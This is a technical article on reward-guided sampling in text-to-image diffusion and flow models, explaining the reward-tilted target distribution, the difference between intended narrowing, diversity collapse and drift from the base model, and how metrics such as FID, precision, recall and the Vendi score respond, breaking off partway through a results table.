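# Diversity Collapse and Drift from the Base Model in Reward-Guided Diffusion Sampling

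## Steering a fixed image generator toward a score

Reward-guided sampling is a way to get better pictures from a text-to-image model without training it further. The user picks a scorer, a function that gives any picture a score, and the sampling procedure uses that score to choose or adjust pictures. Papers also call the scorer a reward model or a verifier, and they call the unsteered model the base model or the prior. Steering usually raises the score, but it also tends to make the pictures resemble one another and move away from what the base model would have produced alone.

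### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program takes a real picture x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The weight αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so almost nothing of the picture remains at the last time step. The network receives xₜ, the time t and usually a caption, and learns to predict the noise ε. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) describes both adding and removing noise as differential equations, and shows that the reverse direction needs only the gradient of the log density of the noisy pictures, which a network can estimate. Researchers call this gradient "the score",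 but it is unrelated to the number a scorer gives.

The starting noise is the seed. For the prompt "A steaming cup of coffee", one seed might become a white mug on a windowsill, and another an espresso glass seen from above.

Most recent generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. One of them, FLUX.1-dev, has 12 billion parameters and is used in many steering experiments. As *Chameleon* (2026) describes the model, an autoencoder compresses pictures into smaller arrays called latents, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and the main network works on the latents. *CLaW* (2026) gives the usual path from noise ε to a clean latent z₀ as a straight line, zₛ = (1 − s) · ε + s · z₀, where s runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, z₀ − ε. The sampler follows the predicted velocity in small steps, and a decoder turns the final latent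 into pixels.

The usual unit of compute is the number of function evaluations (NFE), or how many times the network runs. Early diffusion models needed about 1,000 evaluations for one picture. FLUX.1-dev takes 50 steps by default, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used 30 in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, because further steps soon stop improving the picture. In one experiment they used 3,840 evaluations per prompt for search, enough for 128 candidate pictures. NFE doesn't include running the scorer or computing gradients, so two methods with the same NFE can take very different amounts of time.

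### Deterministic and stochastic sampling

One trained network supports samplers that add fresh noise along the way and samplers that add none. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put both into a single update rule:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · (fresh noise)

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise and x̂₀ is its current estimate of the clean image. If σₜ is zero at every step, sampling adds no randomness after the start, and *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) notes that the starting noise then determines the image uniquely. The 2020 experiments found that runs with few steps and runs with many steps produced similar high-level features when they started from the same noise. If σₜ is above zero, the same starting noise can lead to many different images.

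Song and colleagues derived a deterministic equation that in theory samples from the same distribution as the stochastic one. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) adds that the two distributions match at each moment, but individual paths need not. So forty images of coffee cups should be about equally varied with either sampler, apart from numerical error, even though the same seed may produce a different cup.

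Individual paths matter for steering because some methods branch from a half-finished picture. Flow models are deterministic by default, so copies of one partial image stay identical to the end. *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding noise at each step and correcting the drift to keep the distribution at each time the same. In FLUX, with the coffee prompt and the same starting latent each time, the deterministic sampler produced identical pictures, while the stochastic one produced different cups.

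### Scoring an unfinished picture

Scorers expect clean pictures, and a partial image is mostly noise. The way around this is the guess x̂₀, which comes from solving the mixing formula for the picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

Papers call it the Tweedie estimate, after a formula in statistics, or the posterior mean. A flow model has an equivalent, zₛ + (1 − s) × the predicted velocity. The sampler already has the network output for either estimate, so no extra network run is needed.

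The generator's prediction of the finished picture is the average of all the clean pictures that could have led to the current noisy one. Late in sampling, those pictures are nearly alike, so the average looks like a picture. Early on, the noise could still become a mug or a glass, so the average is a blur. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting approximation in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*. A method needs the average reward over the possible finished pictures, but it uses the reward of the average picture instead. The two rewards can differ greatly. If half the possible finished pictures show a good cup from above and half show a good cup from the side, every one would score well, but their blurred average might score badly.

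Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models Without Reward Over-Optimization*, start the reward's weight at zero and raise it as the estimate improves. However, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* that late steering has little effect because the high-level features have already settled, and that each new base model requires a new search for the period when steering works.

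### What the common scorers measure

Most image experiments draw on a short list of scorers:

- The LAION aesthetic predictor estimates how highly people would rate a picture's visual quality. It does not take the prompt as input.
- CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches a text, using a network that learned from 400 million image–text pairs.
- ImageReward predicts general human preference. Its training data are people's ratings and rankings for match with the prompt, visual appeal and harmlessness.
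- PickScore predicts which picture a user would choose for a prompt, and learned from an open dataset of such choices called Pick-a-Pic.
- HPSv2, the second Human Preference Score, also predicts which pictures people prefer for a prompt, from a different dataset.
- A classifier gives the probability that a picture belongs to a chosen class, and the logarithm of that probability serves as the reward.
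- A vision-language model can score a picture by answering a question about it. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, asked whether a neon sign clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE", and took the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

These scores measure different things, and raising one can lower another. Ma and colleagues searched for high-scoring FLUX.1-dev images on 200 varied prompts. Choosing images by aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Choosing by CLIPScore raised it from 0.71 to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68. A common precaution is to steer with one scorer and check the results with others not used for steering.

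All seven rate one picture at a time, so none of them measures how much the pictures differ from each other. Forty copies of an excellent picture of a coffee cup get the same average score as forty different, equally good pictures of coffee cups.

### Where the score enters

*Steepest Guidance* (2026) divides steering methods into those that select among samples and those that guide each sample. Grouping them by when they use the score gives four families.

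**Best-of-n and noise search.** Both methods score finished pictures. Best-of-n makes n pictures of the coffee cup from n seeds and keeps the highest-scoring one, which multiplies the NFE by n. It works with any scorer because it uses only the score. Noise search also uses the scores to choose which seeds to try next. In the version that Ma and colleagues call zero-order search, the program tries several seeds close to the current one, moves to the best of them and repeats.

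**Gradient guidance** applies the score inside the denoising steps. At each step, the sampler forms the Tweedie estimate, scores it, computes the gradient of the score with respect to the noisy image, and adds a multiple of that gradient to the step. Uehara and colleagues derive this rule by multiplying the base model's Gaussian step by exp(λ × predicted reward), where λ sets the strength, and treating the reward as linear over so short a step. The result is the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by λσₜ² times the gradient. The scorer has to be differentiable, and computing the gradients takes a lot of time and memory. In the Best-of-N Guidance tests, generating four images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller model, took 7 seconds and 8.9 GB of memory without steering, and 58 seconds and 28 GB with a standard gradient method called universal guidance.

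**Particle resampling** denoises several partial images, called particles, in parallel and uses their scores to choose which ones to continue. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) score each particle's Tweedie estimate at chosen steps and convert the scores into weights in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*. The program then draws a new set of particles with replacement, in proportion to the weights, and fresh noise makes the copies diverge. Suppose four particles have estimated rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 2, and the weight is the exponential of the reward. The last particle then has about a 71% chance of filling each of the four places, so on average it fills almost three. The scorer need not be differentiable, but the sampler must be stochastic, because a deterministic sampler would keep the copies identical.

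**Noise optimisation** uses gradient steps to adjust the starting noise so that the finished picture scores higher. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the picture. A program repeatedly generates a picture, scores it, carries the gradient back through the decoder and every denoising step to the starting noise, and changes the noise slightly. This avoids scoring blurry intermediate pictures, because the score is computed only on finished ones. Ma and colleagues said the approach would take prohibitive amounts of time and memory for large models. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found no significant advantage over zero-order search.

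Methods often combine these families. The test-time alignment method of Kim and colleagues uses gradient guidance to move its particles and resampling to choose among them. At each step, Best-of-N Guidance finds the partial image with the best Tweedie estimate and pulls the others toward it, without copying or dropping any.

### Why steer instead of fine-tuning

An alternative to steering is to fine-tune the model to score higher. Singhal and colleagues object that this requires expensive training and ties the model to one reward, whereas a steering method can change scorers from one image to the next. In their tests with ImageReward, a steered model with 0.8 billion parameters followed prompts more faithfully than a fine-tuned model with 2.6 billion, and sampled faster. Steering also works on fine-tuned models, so the two approaches can be combined.

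However, steering requires extra computation for every picture, whereas fine-tuning requires it only once. A search that uses 2,880 evaluations on a picture that normally takes 30 needs about 96 times as much computation, and none of it carries over to the next prompt.

Heavy fine-tuning on an aesthetic or CLIP reward can collapse a model onto a single kind of high-reward image. Ma and colleagues argue that their search cannot ruin individual pictures in this way, because it keeps the model's weights fixed and selects only pictures that the model could have made. That seems right for methods that choose among finished samples. The argument applies poorly to gradient guidance, which changes the sampling steps and can produce pictures that the base model would rarely make. Even for selection, it covers only the plausibility of each picture and doesn't rule out a set of plausible pictures that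 are all nearly the same.

### Forty seeds, one cup

Suppose someone runs the coffee prompt with forty seeds. Without steering, the model produces forty clearly different pictures. They show mugs and glasses in kitchens and cafés, some seen from above and a few without much steam. If each of the forty is then steered toward an aesthetic score, the average score rises, but most of the pictures now show a single ceramic cup on a dark table, lit from behind.

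The example is invented, but researchers have reported each part of it. Ma and colleagues found that the variance of their ImageNet samples dropped significantly as the search budget grew. Uehara and colleagues warn that resampling can fill a whole batch with the same sample. Dandapanthula and Boffi saw images move away from the base model when they guided FLUX.1-dev with a reward for brightness inside a circle at the top right of the frame. Plain guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder specified in the prompt. When the reward was for blueness, plain guidance removed the orange from a fox's fur.

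The user asked for some narrowing of the outputs. If a scorer rates cups with visible steam higher, cups without steam should become rarer. The reward-tilted distribution, which is the base distribution reweighted by exp(λ × reward), determines how much rarer they should be.

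## Intended narrowing, diversity collapse and drift from the base model

For a given prompt, the formula for the reward-tilted distribution is

p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) / Z

where r(x) is the score of picture x and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 this is just the base model. Kim and colleagues read it as a Bayesian posterior. Suppose a program draws pictures from the base model and keeps each one with a probability proportional to exp(λ · r(x)). The pictures it keeps then follow p* exactly. They are usually less varied than the full set, so some loss of variety comes with the goal itself, before any sampler makes a mistake.

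### Deriving the target

A user who only maximised the average score would end up with one picture. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that the best distribution for that goal puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring image. This holds for any scorer, even a perfect one. The usual remedy is to charge a price for moving away from the base model:

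maximise E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p_base)

Here q is the steered distribution and E_q is the average over pictures x drawn from it. KL(q ‖ p_base) is E_q[log(q(x) / p_base(x))], which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

The solution takes two lines. Taking logarithms of the formula for p* gives log p_base(x) = log p*(x) − λ · r(x) + log Z. Putting this into the KL term cancels the reward, and the whole objective becomes

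(log Z − KL(q ‖ p*)) / λ

Only the KL term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals p*. The reward-tilted distribution p* is therefore the unique optimum.

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni et al., 2026) shows that the same tilted distribution is also the closest to the base model in KL divergence among all distributions that reach a chosen average score. The method looks for the smallest λ that is enough for each prompt. If the base model already does well on a prompt, λ can be zero and the distribution doesn't need to narrow.

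The exponential form depends on measuring closeness by KL divergence. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, point out that no distance is canonical for this purpose and that other choices lead to other targets. Most steering papers use KL, so p* is the target for most methods.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose a "picture" is a single number x, the base model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is r(x) = −(x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1. With λ = 1, the exponent of the tilted density is

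−x²/2 − (x − 1)² = −(3/2) · (x − 2/3)² − 1/3

This is a normal distribution with mean 2/3, two thirds of the way from the base model's mean to the best value, and variance 1/3, down from 1. The average score rises from −2 to about −0.44, and the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.44 nats. None of these changes are sampling error, because no sampler was involved.

The target narrows the spread as well as moving the mean because this gives a higher total on the objective. A normal distribution with mean 2/3 and variance 1 is closer to the base model, at 0.22 nats, but its average score is only −1.11. Its total is −1.33, against −0.88 for the narrower target. Samples far from x = 1 score so low that removing them raises the average score by more than it increases the distance from the base model. For other values of λ, the target has mean 2λ/(1 + 2λ) and variance 1/(1 + 2λ), which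 follows from the general Gaussian formula of Dandapanthula and Boffi. At λ = 10 the variance is below 0.05.

A tilt doesn't always narrow the outputs, though. With the score r(x) = x, the same base distribution moves to mean λ and keeps its variance of 1. A tilt can add variety if it raises the share of a kind of picture that the base model rarely makes. Tilts usually narrow the outputs because most scorers give some region higher scores than everything around it.

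### How narrow a correct target can be

The constant Z cancels when two pictures are compared, which gives a simple rule. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on fine-tuning, write it as

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = [p_base(x₁) / p_base(x₂)] · exp(λ · (r(x₁) − r(x₂)))

Small differences in score become large differences in probability. Take two coffee cups that the base model produces equally often, with scores 0.5 apart. At λ = 20, the higher-scoring cup should appear about 22,000 times as often. Roughly one in 550 batches of forty seeds would include the lower-scoring cup.

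Two papers draw opposite conclusions from this target. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which is about language models, argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every output a probability above zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the objective itself causes the collapse, because a weak penalty leaves effectively one solution. Both are right about the mathematics, but GX-Chen and colleagues have the better argument in practice, because someone who looks at forty pictures is very unlikely to see an output with a probability of one in 22,000.

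### Three changes that share a name

GX-Chen and colleagues use "collapse" for narrowing that even a perfect sampler would produce. It helps to distinguish this from sampling errors, because a user can fix a narrow target by lowering λ or changing the scorer, but needs a better sampler to fix a sampling error. Intended narrowing, diversity collapse and drift from the base model need separate names.

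- Intended narrowing is the loss of variety that the reward-tilted distribution requires. In the example above, it is the fall in variance from 1 to 1/3.
- Diversity collapse is any narrowing beyond that. One common form of gradient guidance, for instance, leaves a variance of about 0.14 on the same example.
- Drift into near-empty regions means producing pictures that the base model would almost never make. It is the dangerous part of prior drift, which covers any movement away from the base distribution, including the 0.44 nats in the example.

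The literature often calls all of these "reward hacking". Jena and colleagues use the term for a model that produces only a very small subset of samples. Dandapanthula and Boffi use it for raising reward while reducing fidelity to the learned distribution. He and colleagues use it only when optimising the scorer makes the pictures worse than the base model's by the true standard of quality. Forty identical, excellent pictures of a cup would therefore count as reward hacking under the first definition but not the third.

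Diversity collapse is easy to see in toy problems because the target is known. Kim and colleagues used mixtures of several Gaussian clusters as the base distribution. The tilted target still had several clusters, but the fine-tuning methods they tried covered only some of them, so the methods rather than the target caused the loss of diversity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way this can happen in language models. If the trained model can't represent the target, a strong reward pushes it toward a high-reward distribution it can represent, which may cover only a handful of outputs. Sampling errors can also leave the variance above its target value, as Dandapanthula and Boffi show for noise schedules used in practice.

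With real images nobody knows p* exactly, but the ratio rule offers a test in principle. Images with equal scores get equal weights, so the target keeps them in the same proportions as the base model. If the base model makes equal numbers of mugs and glasses among cups that score 6.2, a correct sampler does too. Any loss of variety among images with the same score is collapse. Exact ties are rare, so a tester would have to use bands of similar scores.

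### Where a scorer is least reliable

If all scores lie within a range of width R, a tilt multiplies the probability of any kind of picture by at most exp(λR). With scores between 4 and 7 and λ = 2, that limit is about 400, so a kind of picture that the base model makes once in a billion samples should still appear less than once in two million. If steered runs produce it regularly, the sampler is not sampling from the target distribution.

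The scores of such pictures are unreliable. As He and colleagues explain, learned scorers such as ImageReward train on a finite set of human preferences and are accurate only within that set's distribution. Outside it they extrapolate, and some of the extrapolated scores will be too high. A procedure that searches for high scores will find those first. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) adds that methods working directly on pixels or latents are prone to raising the score through noise patterns with no visible meaning.

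Images that are rare under the base model aren't necessarily rare in the scorer's training data, because the two models were trained on different data. An unusual painting style, for example, might be rare in one dataset and common in the other. But the raters judged recognisable pictures, so an image that no ordinary generator would make is likely to be unlike the images in both datasets. Some evidence also suggests that bad scores are concentrated in a small group of samples. In their fine-tuning experiments, He and colleagues looked for samples that the training scorer ranked much higher than two other scorers did. Applying the KL penalty to only the 10% or so with the largest gap was enough to prevent reward hacking.

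A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scorers with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. Suppose one picture in a million has a score 1,000 points too high. Raising the share of such pictures to 1% adds about 10 points to the average score but only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence, and the other 99% of the pictures are no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with no more real value than the base model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty does produce real gains. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, but they studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, not image steering.

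### Seeds, prompts and particles

Diversity also depends on which pictures are compared. Within-prompt diversity compares pictures made from different seeds for one prompt. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) measures it in a typical way, by generating n images with n seeds and identical settings, averaging the distances between all pairs, and then averaging the results over prompts. Cross-prompt diversity compares pictures made for different prompts. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how well image generators depict different cultures, similarly measures variety across seeds for one cultural artefact separately from variety across a whole category of artefacts.

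Diversity within prompts and diversity across prompts can change independently. For any single feature, such as brightness, the variance over a large collection of images is the average variance within each prompt plus the variance of the prompts' averages. Steering might produce the same cup for every coffee prompt and the same fox for every fox prompt, while the two sets still look nothing alike. Or the cups could vary in shape and angle while every picture, fox or cup, took on the same dark background and golden light. Averaging within-prompt distances would miss the second change.

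Similarity among the particles of one run is a separate matter, and its importance depends on how many of the images the user receives. Gourabathina and colleagues run four particles and return only the highest-scoring picture. Copied particles may end up alike, but the user sees only one, and forty separate runs could still give forty different cups. Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, return all four pictures so that the user can choose. For a prompt about two colliding viruses, a standard resampling method returned four nearly identical images, which left the user little to choose from.

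Such a batch can be faulty even if each picture is correct. Suppose a program draws one picture from p* and copies it three times. Each of the four pictures, taken alone, follows the target distribution, but four independent draws would have differed from one another. A test that pools one picture from each of many runs would not detect the copying.

### Hard cases

Jena and colleagues show six pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn from a fine-tuned model. The scores are high, but the pose and background barely change, while the base model varied both. Each picture may still be plausible. In that case the outputs haven't drifted into regions where the base model has almost no probability, but their KL divergence from the base model is still large. If they stay inside a region that holds a thousandth of the base probability, and are otherwise distributed as before, the divergence is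 log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. So KL alone can't distinguish repetition from broken pictures. Whether the repetition counts as collapse depends on λ, since a strong enough tilt would make the target distribution itself this narrow.

In the opposite case, the sampler drifts from the base model without narrowing and produces a varied set of broken images. Forty cups, each deformed differently, are far apart by most distance measures, so a diversity score might rise. Zhai and colleagues address a related problem by giving low-scoring images less weight in their diversity term, but this helps only if the scorer gives broken images low scores.

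Some prompts have one right answer. Forty samples for a flat drawing of the French flag that fills the frame should be nearly identical, so a low diversity score is not a fault. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) finds that variety across seeds falls markedly as prompts grow more complex, even without steering. The right comparison is therefore with the base model on the same prompt. A loss of diversity relative to the base model can still be welcome if the lost images were wrong, such as flags with the stripes in the wrong order. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes this point about language models, where removing wrong answers lowers the total variety but need not reduce variety among the correct ones. *T-DIG* (2026) applies a similar rule to images by instructing a model to write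 varied prompts that must keep every detail of the user's prompt but may change everything else.

A reward can also be chosen to make samples alike. Kim and colleagues mention a user who wants only pictures of one specific cartoon character. Showing only that character is intended narrowing. If the pictures also share one pose and one background, the ratio rule helps to decide whether that narrowing is intended too. If the scorer gives every pose the same score, the reward gives no reason for the poses to narrow, so losing their variety is collapse. But real scorers seldom score all poses equally. If a scorer rates front views slightly higher, a high λ will nearly eliminate the other views, even with a perfect sampler. Intended narrowing is therefore only the narrowing that the scorer and λ imply, which the user may not want.

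The last difficulty is that the base model may already be narrow. Most text-to-image runs use classifier-free guidance, a setting that exaggerates the prompt's effect on each denoising step and usually reduces variety. Jena and colleagues set it to 7.5 for one model and 5.0 for another. Tuning a model to generate in very few steps can also affect variety. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) compares several such models and finds clear differences in how much their pictures vary across seeds. The sensible reference is the base model run without the scorer, at the same guidance setting. A narrow base model has little variety to lose, so a small loss under steering doesn't mean that the final pictures are varied.

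### Whether the base model deserves to be the standard

All these definitions measure loss against the base model. The argument for this choice is that the base model captures what the scorer does not measure. Uehara and colleagues label the two factors of the target this way, with the base distribution supplying "naturalness" and the reward supplying "high functionality". A scorer for blueness contains no information about how a fox is built or whether a hand has five fingers. The base model learned such things from an enormous number of pictures, and the formula preserves them only by keeping samples close to the base model.

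But the base model also learned things that nobody wants to preserve. Kim and colleagues observe that its training data are large and uncurated, while users want attractive pictures that follow the prompt, not random internet images. Jena and colleagues add that such models can produce unsafe pictures and undesirable styles. When the preferred pictures look systematically different from the base model's, penalizing distance from the base model discourages the change the user asked for.

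He et al. and GX-Chen et al. raise a subtler objection. By the ratio rule, two images with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model, however strong the tilt. If the base model rarely generates one of them only because it was rare in the training data, steering will never correct that.

Two alternatives change how much the base model counts. Zhai and colleagues keep the base distribution but cut off everything below a minimum score, so that pictures above the floor gain nothing from scoring higher still. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all good outputs become equally likely. An invented example with three kinds of coffee cup shows the effect:

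| Kind of cup | Score | Base model | Tilt, λ = 20 | Floor at 0.8 | All good outputs equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug | 1.0 | 70% | 93% | 70% | 33% |
| Espresso glass | 0.9 | 29% | 5% | 29% | 33% |
| Enamel camping cup | 1.0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 33% |

The tilt nearly removes the glass because of a score difference of 0.1, which may be smaller than the scorer's error. The floor avoids this but leaves the enamel cup rare. Equal shares fix both problems and look best if the scores are right. But they carry a serious risk for images, because a picture's low probability under the base model is sometimes the only sign that its high score is a mistake, and equal shares ignore that probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested their method on language models and on a model that designs molecules, so it is unclear how well it would work with a learned image scorer.

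How much to rely on the base model as a reference probably depends on how good it is. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches that conclusion for language models, where staying close to the base model preserves diversity if that model is capable and hinders learning if it is weak. For steering with fixed weights, the base model is a good standard for measuring what the scorer changed, since the same seeds can be run with and without the scorer, but it is a much weaker standard for what the images should look like.

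## What FID, recall and diversity scores respond to

Measuring how far steering has moved a model's output requires scores for whole sets of pictures. Nearly all the usual measures pass each picture through a pretrained network, which turns it into a list of numbers called features, and then compute statistics on those features. FID, KID, CMMD, precision and recall compare the steered pictures with a reference set. Mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score and a few others use only the steered pictures.

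### Distances from a reference set

FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses Inception-V3, a network that learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, describe the usual recipe. It takes 2,048 features per picture from the layer just before the class scores, fits a Gaussian to each set, and computes

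FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μ is the mean of the features, Σ is their covariance matrix, r marks the reference set and g marks the generated set. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score means the two sets are closer, and the score is zero only when their means and covariances match.

With only one feature per picture, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In the Gaussian example above, the exact tilt at λ = 1 moves the mean from 0 to 2/3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.577. The distance is 0.44 + 0.18 = 0.62, so even a sampler that draws exactly from the tilt doesn't get zero. A set that keeps the base mean also gets 0.62 if its standard deviation shrinks to 0.21 or grows to 1.79. Because FID squares the differences, it can't distinguish lost variety from excess variety.

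KID and CMMD replace the Gaussian fit with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The pictures x and x′ come from one set, y and y′ come from the other, and the kernel k measures how similar two pictures are. If pictures are more similar within the sets than between them, the result is positive. Here too, a lower value means the sets are closer. KID applies a cubic polynomial kernel to Inception features. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) proposed CMMD, which uses the features of CLIP, the image–text network behind CLIPScore. CMMD uses the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) with σ = 10 and multiplies the result by 1,000 to make it readable.

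Precision and recall separate two failures that FID adds together. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines them with nearest neighbours. Around each reference picture, draw a ball in feature space that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. All the balls together make up the reference region, and the generated pictures get a region in the same way. Then

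precision = share of generated pictures inside the reference region

recall = share of reference pictures inside the generated region

Precision and recall both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Low recall means the generated set no longer covers some reference pictures. Low precision means the generated set contains pictures unlike any in the reference set.

A generated picture far from the others gets a very large ball, and *Rarity Score* (2022) warns that such pictures can inflate recall. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the extreme case of a "generator" that outputs only the two training pictures farthest apart. With k = 1, each picture's ball reaches the other picture and covers everything between them, so precision and recall are both 1. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) argues for coverage instead, which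 is the share of reference pictures whose ball contains a generated picture. Its companion metric, density, counts how many reference balls each generated picture falls into.

### Scores that need no reference set

The oldest of these is the Inception Score:

IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

Here p(y|x) is Inception's class probabilities for one picture, and p(y) is their average over the set. The score runs from 1 to 1,000, and higher is better. It rises when each picture clearly belongs to one class and the set spreads evenly over the classes. It is nearly useless for a single prompt, because forty very different coffee cups would mostly share a class. Repetition within a class doesn't lower it either, so a set that repeated one confidently classified picture per class equally often would get the top score.

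Mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs in a set of n pictures:

2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over i < j

A higher score means more varied images, and each score is named after the distance d it uses. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) describes three such distances. LPIPS compares activations at five depths of an image classifier called VGG. DINO distance is the cosine distance between features from DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. DreamSim uses a network tuned to match people's sense of similarity. The values depend heavily on the model and the prompts. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an LPIPS diversity of 0.65 for unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Harrington and colleagues got 0.47 for a different unsteered model on different prompts.

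The Vendi score starts from an n × n matrix K of similarities between pictures. If v₁, …, vₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

Vendi = exp(−Σ vᵢ log vᵢ)

This score is the effective number of different pictures in a set of n, ranging from 1 if all are identical to n if none resemble each other. Harrington and colleagues found an average of 2.0 for four seeds of SDXL-Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, without steering.

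The Vendi score reacts less to a single outlier than mean pairwise distance does. Replacing one of four identical pictures with an unrelated one raises the mean pairwise distance from 0 to half its maximum, but raises the Vendi score only from 1 to 1.75 out of 4. Harrington and colleagues also use a related score, log det(I + K), and give its range for four pictures as 0 to 2.77. But the formula gives log 5, or 1.61, for four identical pictures, so the range is actually 1.61 to 2.77, and a small rise covers more of it than the published range suggests.

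Truncated CLIP entropy (TCE) fits a Gaussian to the CLIP features of a set and computes its entropy along the m directions with the largest variances v₁, …, vₘ:

TCE = (m/2) · log(2πe) + ½ · Σ log vᵢ

A higher TCE means the images are more varied. TCE leaves out the directions in which image features vary least, which makes it usable with far fewer images than there are features. It has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. If every image's features move halfway toward the average, TCE falls by m · log 2, where m is the number of directions kept. For m = 20, that is about 14 nats. Kim and colleagues measure the diversity of their steered images by TCE and mean pairwise LPIPS.

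### Eight clusters on a circle

A small example shows how these measures differ. Suppose each picture has two features, and the base model makes eight kinds of picture equally often. Each kind forms a cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions, and the clusters are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10. For MMD and Vendi, suppose the kernel treats pictures in the same place as identical and all others as unrelated. The table gives the values for very large samples, with the base model as the reference. The last column is the entropy of a Gaussian fit, as in TCE.

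| Change to the set | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall | MMD² | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12.7 | 8 | 6.75 |
| Every second cluster lost | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 12.3 | 4 | 6.75 |
| Four neighbouring clusters lost | 61 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 9.0 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Each cluster shrunk to one repeated picture | 0.0006 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 | 8 | 6.75 |
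| All clusters moved into the gaps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 12.7 | 8 | 6.75 |
| Circle widened to radius 15 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 19.0 | 8 | 7.6 |

Losing half the modes can raise the Fréchet distance by 61 points or leave it unchanged, depending on which half is lost. Four alternate clusters have the same mean and covariance as all eight, and the distance depends only on those two statistics. Shrinkage within the clusters barely changes any score except recall, because the distances between clusters are much larger than those within them. MMD and Vendi would detect it with a narrower kernel. When images leave the base distribution, the scores computed without a reference either stay the same or rise.

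Real features don't behave quite like this. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, altered features of real photographs and counted how often each measure detected the change at the 5% significance level, with 200 pictures per set. Two of the changes to Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, bear directly on steering:

| Change | FID | KID | Recall | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
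| Half the classes dropped | 94% | 82% | 28% | 33% | 5% |
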